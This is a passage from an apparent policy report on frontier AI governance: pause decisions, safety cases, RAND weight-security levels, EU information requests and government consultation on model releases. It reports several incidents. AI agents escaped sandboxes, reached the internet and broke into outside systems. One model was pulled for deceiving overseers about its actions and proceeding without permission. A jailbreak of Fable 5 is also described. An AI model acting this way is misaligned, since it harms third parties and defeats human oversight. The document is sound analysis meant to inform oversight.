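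On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra, which was not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were now sufficient for release.

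These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, and it could have avoided some of them by saying less. But OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and at least once it resumed too early. It restarted the large run only after putting new security requirements in place, but in September an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly got limited access to the internet. Singh reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access for frontier training.

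The new arrangements also had weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the next day, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the systems meant to contain them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for a company to find such faults by searching for them than to hear of them from a victim. The faults also show that a company's claim to have fixed the sandbox should never be its whole case for restarting. By then, Singh reported, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

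In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base. Cancelling the release protected customers, but people and systems inside the company may still be exposed to Astra and those later models.

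In November the company described a more orderly process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. As described, these reviews meet the Future of Life Institute's demand for an assessment before broad internal use. OpenAI says it now also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Four outside groups have agreed to examine its models during training and internal use, which should give some indication of how well the process works.

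### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case could supply the public standard for restarting that OpenAI's pauses lacked. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

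The July test shows what this could mean in practice. A safety case for it would have needed at least three claims, each with evidence:

1. The agents cannot reach the internet or one another.
2. If they do, the company will notice before they harm anyone.
3. Once it notices, staff will stop the run in time.

The internal team's observations in late May contradicted the first claim. The second was weak because chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover the test. On 27 June staff noticed the activity and let the run continue, which disproved the third. If these claims had been written down, the engineer on call would not have had to judge from scratch whether odd network traffic mattered. The traffic would have contradicted the first claim, and permission to continue would have lapsed until somebody corrected the argument.

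Charnock and colleagues cite a similar proposal for reporting, in which a developer updates its report on internal use whenever something invalidates its published safety case. The same trigger would make sense for the run itself.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and unexpected behaviour. The choice of who judges a safety case is at least as big a problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, makes recommendations to the leadership, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove the leadership's power to override the group. If a company writes and reviews its own safety case and can overrule the reviewers, the safety case is a useful record of the company's reasoning but not an independent check.

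### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute says that the leading American developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors do. It singles out version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework and asks the company to reverse the change.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they support slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stop together under terms that others can verify. None has promised to go first. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

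The companies make a serious argument that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the pause may not make the world safer. OpenAI repeated this argument about competition late in the year, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. It proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before continuing development.

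In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That would be a good reason not to pause if outsiders could confirm it. But Rein had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring earlier in the year, and Axios noted that every major AI company had recently reported cyber incidents. A company that relies on its safeguards instead of pausing should show how it tested them and what the tests missed.

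OpenAI's record shows that a company with a weakened pledge may still pause. Its written rules also had some effect, since its framework required the slowdown on Astra. But the argument about competitors is about whether to hold back the development of more capable models. It doesn't justify continuing to run agents that have already escaped their limits, because those agents endanger other people whatever the company's rivals do. OpenAI would have lost very little ground to its rivals by stopping a single hacking test on 27 June.

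## Security against theft and sabotage

Weight security protects a model from theft and sabotage. It is separate from containment, which keeps the model from harming other people. The attack on Hugging Face was a containment failure. The agents did not need a copy of their own weights to carry it out, so the same accident might have happened at a company whose weights nobody could copy. Conversely, if a researcher takes home a laptop holding the weights of a model that nobody is running, the model cannot attack anyone, but anyone who steals the laptop gets the weights.

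A company therefore needs a separate rating for each, although one failure can lead to the other. In July, for example, OpenAI's escaped agents gained the kind of access to a research cluster that someone trying to steal model weights would want.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a finished model. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safeguards.

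### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing model weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access only for staff who need it, basic security training |
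| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, integrity tests for employees |
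| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces another. It recommends two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are enormous and a model's answers are small. If the weights fill two terabytes and the only connection out of the server carries one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, even for an attacker who controls every computer behind that connection. Text answers still get through, and security staff have time to notice the theft. A company with millions of customers needs a faster connection, which shortens the delay. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful, while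 others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others believed no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. The higher levels are therefore informed estimates, and RAND does not present any of the five levels as a compliance standard.

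A company also cannot claim a level just by having most of the measures on the list, because one forgotten copy of the model weights on a poorly protected server can make the other measures irrelevant. The levels do not cover sabotage, since RAND limited its study to theft. A company at SL3 might still be vulnerable to an employee who alters the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden cue.

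### Work on the fifth level

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

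The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March 2026. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and suitable chips. All model development would take place on a network with no outside connection. The model weights would be kept in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. Staff would need the highest of five internal clearances to enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and would have to go in pairs.

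The draft also covers sabotage. Developers would have to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for material planted to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit, however, that nobody can yet detect such material reliably. They also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. The draft has no measures specific to that threat, and this gap has looked more serious since July 2026.

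SL5 would restrict how companies train models. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Current chips also aren't secure enough. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, some of the protection for data in memory depends on the host computer's processor, and chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Private companies may not be able to vet employees thoroughly enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

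It would be unreasonable to mark a company down in 2026 for not having reached SL5. But a company that expects to automate its own AI research within a few years should already be planning the buildings and negotiating with chip suppliers, because it cannot get the necessary facilities and hardware at short notice.

### Employees and suppliers

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that says it is secure against professional hackers may therefore have done little about its own staff. Spies can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of their own people hired.

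In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. Better protection for model weights would not have stopped him, because he took no weights and had legitimate access to the information he did take.

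Suppliers create a similar problem because a company trusts systems it does not run. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for its developer site, had exported some customers' names and email addresses. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The intruder got no weights, but a list of real customers makes it easier to write convincing fraudulent emails. RAND expects a company at SL3 to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including air conditioning equipment. Thiergart and colleagues also propose encrypting connections between buildings twice, with devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

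Contractors and business customers may need access too. RAND lists models running on another organisation's computers as a separate environment to protect. An outsider should therefore ask whether a company's security claims cover every place where the weights exist, or only its own data centres.

Strict control of insiders has a drawback that RAND's security levels do not measure. At SL4, a company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals and runs an advanced programme for monitoring staff. The same monitoring could expose an employee who warns a regulator about a dangerous model. Since outsiders depend heavily on such employees, a company that tightens internal security should also give staff a protected channel for reporting concerns, which its security team cannot monitor.

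### Code and training methods

The files Ding took belong to a category that is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. A company can keep weights in one place as a huge file, but a training method may be a few lines of code or something an engineer can explain in a brief conversation.

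They identified 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge and defined five levels of protection, one for each kind of attacker. The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete method. At the third level, a company formally classifies its secrets and separates its networks. The highest levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

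Those restrictions would slow research and could keep safety staff from learning what other teams are doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which secrets justify them. For judging responsibility, the most important secrets are those that would help someone else build a dangerous model. The theft of a method that only makes a chatbot cheaper to run mainly hurts the company.

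### What the frameworks and the EU Code require

METR found in its December 2025 comparison that most safety frameworks commit companies to protecting against stronger attackers as a model becomes more dangerous. This table shows requirements from three companies' frameworks, in the versions METR compared, and from the EU Code of Practice.

| Rules | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protection against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company |
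| OpenAI, version 2 | "High", such as meaningful help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | "Appropriate security controls" during development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help with such weapons that could add to harm at a severe scale | Roughly SL2 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Full automation of AI research | Roughly SL4 |
| EU Code of Practice | Any model with systemic risk | A security goal that names the expected attackers, including insiders and outside groups other than states |

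For models that give broadly similar help with weapons, Anthropic's version called for protection against most insiders, while the level Google DeepMind recommended does not cover them. The OpenAI rule that METR quotes does not specify an attacker, so an outsider cannot tell how strong its "appropriate" controls must be. All three companies can claim that their security rises with risk, but they may be defending similar models against very different attackers.

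The gap matters even more for a model that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching that point as a primary case for SL5, one level above the SL4 that Google DeepMind recommends. Their argument is stronger, because such a model would be a top-priority target for a major state, and SL4 is designed for a state's more routine operations. But no company can yet achieve SL5. A company that fully automates AI research before it can do so will have to hold the model back or accept that a determined state could probably steal it.

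If a company can continue after missing its own security target, the target states what the company intends but doesn't limit the risk it takes. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute criticised for weakening the pledge to pause.

The EU Code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The Code's measures cover physical security, insider threats and access controls such as multifactor authentication. California's SB 53 helpfully requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification as well as transfer, but it does not specify how good that protection must be.

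### Why outsiders know so little

A detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief work out which alarms to avoid and which employees to approach. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish some security information. But without any information, outsiders cannot distinguish a cautious company from a careless one.

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is named for the security of model weights, and the institute says companies disclose too little for it to assess the subject. A study of companies' voluntary promises to the White House also found little public evidence about weight security. Even specialists rely on estimates. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated developers' security herself because the real position was "not publicly stated anywhere".

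She also said that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND's second security level (SL2) requires weights to stay on servers. If she was right, some developers had not met even this basic requirement, and the public could not find out which.

### The European Commission's requests

A regulator can ask for details that a company should not publish. The EU AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions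 covered safety, security and training. They included how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

The Commission did not initially name the companies, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

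ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The expected proceedings concern containment, so they are not evidence that either company guards its weights badly.

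### Can a company prove its security without exposing it?

Confidential filing has a clear advantage over public disclosure. The AI Office can compare answers from more than 30 companies, see which ones leave out insider threats, and follow up on vague replies, while thieves learn nothing unless they break into the Office itself. But a collection of so many companies' defences would itself be worth stealing, so the Office should ask for only the technical detail it needs and protect what it receives accordingly.

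The public learns nothing unless the regulator publishes its conclusions. A company can also report only what it knows, so one that has not noticed a theft will honestly but wrongly say that none occurred. Virkkunen told journalists that AI companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

Independent attestation could help outsiders judge a company's security, because an assessor tests the defences and publishes a conclusion without the details. At SL3, RAND expects companies to hire an elite outside team, give it access to designs and code, and have it test attacks by insiders. Any company claiming SL3 should therefore have such results, and publishing the conclusion would take little extra work. The published statement must list the systems the team examined, since a certificate for a customer service may not cover the computers used for training. How the company chose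 and paid the assessor matters too.

Attestation works best at the lower and middle levels, because a skilled team can imitate a criminal group or a disgruntled employee fairly well but cannot easily imitate a state with secret tools and years to prepare. Many of RAND's experts also said that the vast majority of such state attacks they knew of had never become public. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 therefore deserves less confidence than a claim to have reached SL2, even if the same assessor supports both.

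Companies could also publish a short summary of results:

- the strongest attacker the defences are meant to stop, and whether that includes insiders
- the models and places the claim covers
- roughly how many people can copy the weights
- the date of the last outside test, and who carried it out
- the share of serious faults that the company has since fixed

A company can publish a summary of its security, or an outside assessor's conclusion, without telling an attacker how to get in. The best objection is that admitting to weak security would attract criminals who had been looking elsewhere. That is a good reason to tell a regulator first and publish after fixing the worst faults, but not to stay silent permanently, because a capable state will investigate the company anyway, and secrecy then mainly keeps customers and the public uninformed. If a company publishes neither a summary nor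 an assessor's conclusion, its security should be rated "unknown". The absence of a reported theft shouldn't raise that rating, since a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights still has reason to protect them until then, because it may still be testing whether the model is safe to publish. If someone stole the weights during that time, the developer could lose the chance to withhold the model, and nobody could recall the copies. After publication, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, because anyone can download one.

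A leak can do harm even if the company plans to publish some of its models. Before its 2024 report, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral, which both also publish weights.

Protection from sabotage matters at least as much for an open developer as for a closed one. If an employee plants a hidden flaw in a model before its release, every user downloads the flaw, and the developer cannot force them to install a corrected version. The developer should control who can change the weights and publish a digital fingerprint so that users can check that their copy is genuine. It may also have unreleased models, customer data and research secrets that need the same protection as a closed developer's.

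The EU rules mostly follow this logic. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not automatically exempt a developer from the AI Act's security duties. Under the Code of Practice, developers must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The Code also exempts a model less capable than one already available for download, because stealing it would give a thief little new.

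A developer that publishes its weights should therefore not be graded on protecting them from theft, but should be graded as usual on everything else. The decision to publish should be judged separately because it gives the model to every type of attacker in RAND's table, from amateurs to major states. If a developer would have needed SL4 security to keep a model safely, it has to explain why the model is safe to publish.

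## Consulting governments before decisions are made

A company has consulted a government if it told officials enough, early enough, for their answer to change what it did next. This requires the company to ask before it decides, give officials enough information to judge the decision, and be willing to act on their reply. If officials approve the plan, nothing visibly changes, but the exchange still counts as consultation if an objection would have led to a different decision.

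A company that consults a government about one decision may not have consulted it about others. A government that tests a model a month before release can influence the release, but the company may already have used the model internally for half a year without consulting any government.

### Contacts that fall short of consultation

A company that tells a government about something after it has happened is only notifying it, not consulting it. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, the company identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. A prompt message to the right person would have been much better, but it still would not have been consultation, because Australia could no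 longer influence the decision to run the agent.

A courtesy briefing takes place before a launch but after the company has decided to go ahead. Suppose executives show a minister a new model on Monday and customers get it on Tuesday. The minister may learn a lot, but the company has already booked the advertising and set up the servers, and is very unlikely to cancel the launch whatever she says.

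A company lobbies when it tries to change what the government does. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cut the voluntary review period for new models from 90 days to 30 before President Trump signed the order in June, and quotes Politico calling the result a victory for the industry. Officials may discuss both a new model and the rules for such models in one meeting, so a long list of meetings is little evidence of consultation.

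A company that consults a government still makes the decision itself and remains responsible for it, whereas a company that asks permission cannot proceed without a yes. The June order, reproduced in the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), creates no power to license new models. Yet four weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the language of permission when he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

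### The channels open to a company

| Channel | What the company provides | When | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISSI, the US testing body | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | No |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Access to models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | No |
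| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Access to models and their safeguards | Often before release | No |
| EU AI Office | Notice that a model counts as a systemic risk, then a report on its risks and safeguards | Notice within two weeks, report by the time the model goes on the market | The notice is a legal duty, and the report is how signatories of the Code of Practice meet theirs |
| California, under SB 53 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Yes |
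| White House Accord | No report to the government | Does not apply | No |
| Anthropic's agreement with Singapore | Research, data and technical exchanges, but no early access | Continuing | Probably not, since such memoranda usually state intentions |

The American testing agreements come closest to consultation as defined here, though each company chooses whether to act on the test results. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which uses CAISSI's earlier name, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings. Testing a model with its refusals removed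 lets officials see what a thief or a successful attacker could get from it, which the public version may hide.

The June order added a second American route, which the White House finalised in August. Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". This is stricter than the review before public release that news reports usually describe. For a model like Mythos Preview, the government would get access before the first outside companies did. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, based on hacking ability alone. The framework would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology, or the months of internal use before any release.

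Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House withheld the framework's text, the test measures and the date companies would start using it.

The EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the company knows that it will. The notice may therefore come during training, but it contains little about what the model can do. The fuller report under the Code of Practice sets out the company's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead, but the AI Office may receive it as late as the day the model goes on the market. A company that submits the report that day can comply with the Code without having consulted anyone. The Act still lets the Commission require the company to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

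California's summaries are the only channel in the table designed to cover companies' internal use of models. They are also slow, since all 42 days of Mythos Preview's internal use could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop internal use based on a summary, and a company does not have to wait for a reply. A company could turn the summaries into consultation by sending them before it widens access to a model and asking for comments.

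The president signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but it is not a consultation agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these reports goes to a government, and the Accord appoints no official auditor and sets no common test method.

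The administration discusses progress with the companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI has tied its agreements with private evaluators to the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. These steps may improve a company's internal control, but the Accord does not prove that a company consults the government.

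Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore, signed on 13 October 2026, provides for technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, and for sharing research and data (The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*). Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the region, said it gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release (The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Singaporean organisations can apply to use launched models for security testing. The agreement may help Singapore's testers build skills they will need later, but it doesn't let Singapore influence a release.

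### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company gave it to selected partners on 7 April. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the company had worked closely with the US government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order. That puts the start of this work around 21 April, two weeks after the partners got the model. Participants included the Commerce and Treasury departments, two White House offices and national security agencies. Anthropic also mentions nearly two years of earlier cooperation on pre-release testing, so American testers may well have seen Mythos Preview sooner.

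According to PPC Land (2026), the European Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos only on 1 June, 55 days after the limited release. By then Europe could no longer influence the decision to release Mythos, and it had just eight days in which it might have influenced the release of Anthropic's successor model, Fable 5.

The effect on American policy is easier to trace than any effect on Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that concern over Mythos triggered the June order. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from general release was cautious, but being cautious is different from consulting governments. To credit the company with consulting on Mythos Preview, an assessor would need a date before 7 April on which officials had the model, and some sign that Anthropic would have changed its plans if they had objected.

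### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has the better evidence of consultation for Fable 5, but the US government still directed it to suspend access to the model. It released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

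Amazon researchers then found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Amazon's security team reportedly took this to the White House (InfoQ (2026)). At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The programmer Simon Willison lost access at 9:59 that evening (Willison (2026)). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

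Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no details and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong reason to play down the finding.

The government also has a serious argument. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release widely without its safeguards. If users could easily get past those safeguards, the government had reason to worry about the public version. An official who had a report of a bypass but no agreed way to grade its severity could reasonably have feared that it was very serious.

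The two sides spent the next two weeks doing work they could have done before launch. They reviewed Amazon's report together, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

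American officials had tested the safeguards before release, yet other officials in the same government treated the first reported bypass as an emergency. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, also houses CAISI. Access to the model had not led the two sides to agree on which findings would justify withdrawing it. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If both sides had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have used it to grade Amazon's finding in June.

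Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign its own engineers to help the testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes. These are good commitments, but they centre on broad release and do not offer the government a say before Anthropic's staff start using a model.

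### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a clear opportunity to consult governments about GPT-6 Astra. Officials knew from the company's announcement on 7 August 2026 that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI did not declare it ready for release until 1 September, 25 days later.

In the announcement, OpenAI told governments only what it told everyone else, so the announcement was not consultation. The delay isn't good evidence of consultation either, because OpenAI's own framework required it whether or not any government replied. The White House had finalised its testing framework only four days before the announcement and had not disclosed when companies would begin to use it, so the dates don't show whether Astra went through that process.

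A government test of Astra would count in OpenAI's favour if testers had a version of the model with its refusals removed before 1 September, and if OpenAI was prepared to change the safeguards or the release date in response to their findings. A test that finished after OpenAI had committed to a date would still give the government useful knowledge, but it would provide little evidence about whether OpenAI consults governments.

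*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had already asked OpenAI to limit an earlier release, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. By July, ordinary customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor should ask OpenAI what the government said in between, because the company may have satisfied the officials, waited for them to change their minds or gone ahead regardless.

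### Does consultation make development safer?

There are two reasons to consult a government before a release. The developer profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk, and the government knows things the developer doesn't, such as which hospitals run outdated software or what a hostile state is trying to build. There is little direct evidence that consultation helps. NIST says its agreements have encouraged voluntary improvements to products, but its announcement gives no example. The new Fable 5 classifier is a documented improvement, but it resulted from an order made after release. If Anthropic's tests are right, it also blocked something that weaker models would do anyway.

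Critics doubt that officials know enough to give good advice. CAISSI has a small budget and has lacked a permanent leader, and officials issued the Fable 5 order without publishing a comparison with other models. The June order gave much of the testing to the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, whose expertise in hacking doesn't qualify them to judge whether a model deceives its supervisors. Companies can lend engineers and computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do, but testers who depend on a company's staff may find it harder to contradict the company. Officials' weak expertise is a good reason to give them more time and better material. It also makes it reasonable for a company to reject poor advice, provided it records why.

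Regulatory capture is a harder problem, because the companies that consult most also help to write the rules. Anthropic worked with the government on the approach behind the June order. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the resulting framework is secret, and that the large companies have read it while open-source developers largely have not. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups from left and right, asks the president to publish the framework and warns that sharing it only with the largest developers could entrench those companies' models.

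Investment can create similar ties. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 (*Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, The Straits Times). A government with a large stake in a developer could lose money if its testers publish a harsh finding, though this doesn't show that Singapore's testers are lenient with the company.

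Publishing the rules would help prevent capture without exposing any test. The coalition accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts for security reasons. But secrecy seems to be growing. Administration officials reportedly told CAISSI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. A company can partly make up for this by publishing when it consulted officials, what they tested and what the company changed, without the technical findings.

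Events give more support to the fear of political pressure. Before the White House finalised its framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about whether it was truly voluntary. The June order disclaims any licensing power, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to the same effect. Lutnick then spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which could mean much more than safety. The government also has its own uses for such models. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. An agency that wants a powerful model for hacking may give less weight to the danger of developing it.

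Refusing to consult would not have prevented the order against Anthropic. The order followed a report from Amazon, and the government could have used its export powers against a company it had never spoken to. A company that has shown officials its tests is better placed to argue that an order is mistaken. The more lasting solution is a law that sets out when the government may block a model, what evidence it needs and what right of appeal the company has. Anthropic has called for a statutory process like this. Until one exists, a company should consult on safety and put the exchange in writing, so that others can later see whether officials asked for anything unrelated to safety.

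### Which governments to consult

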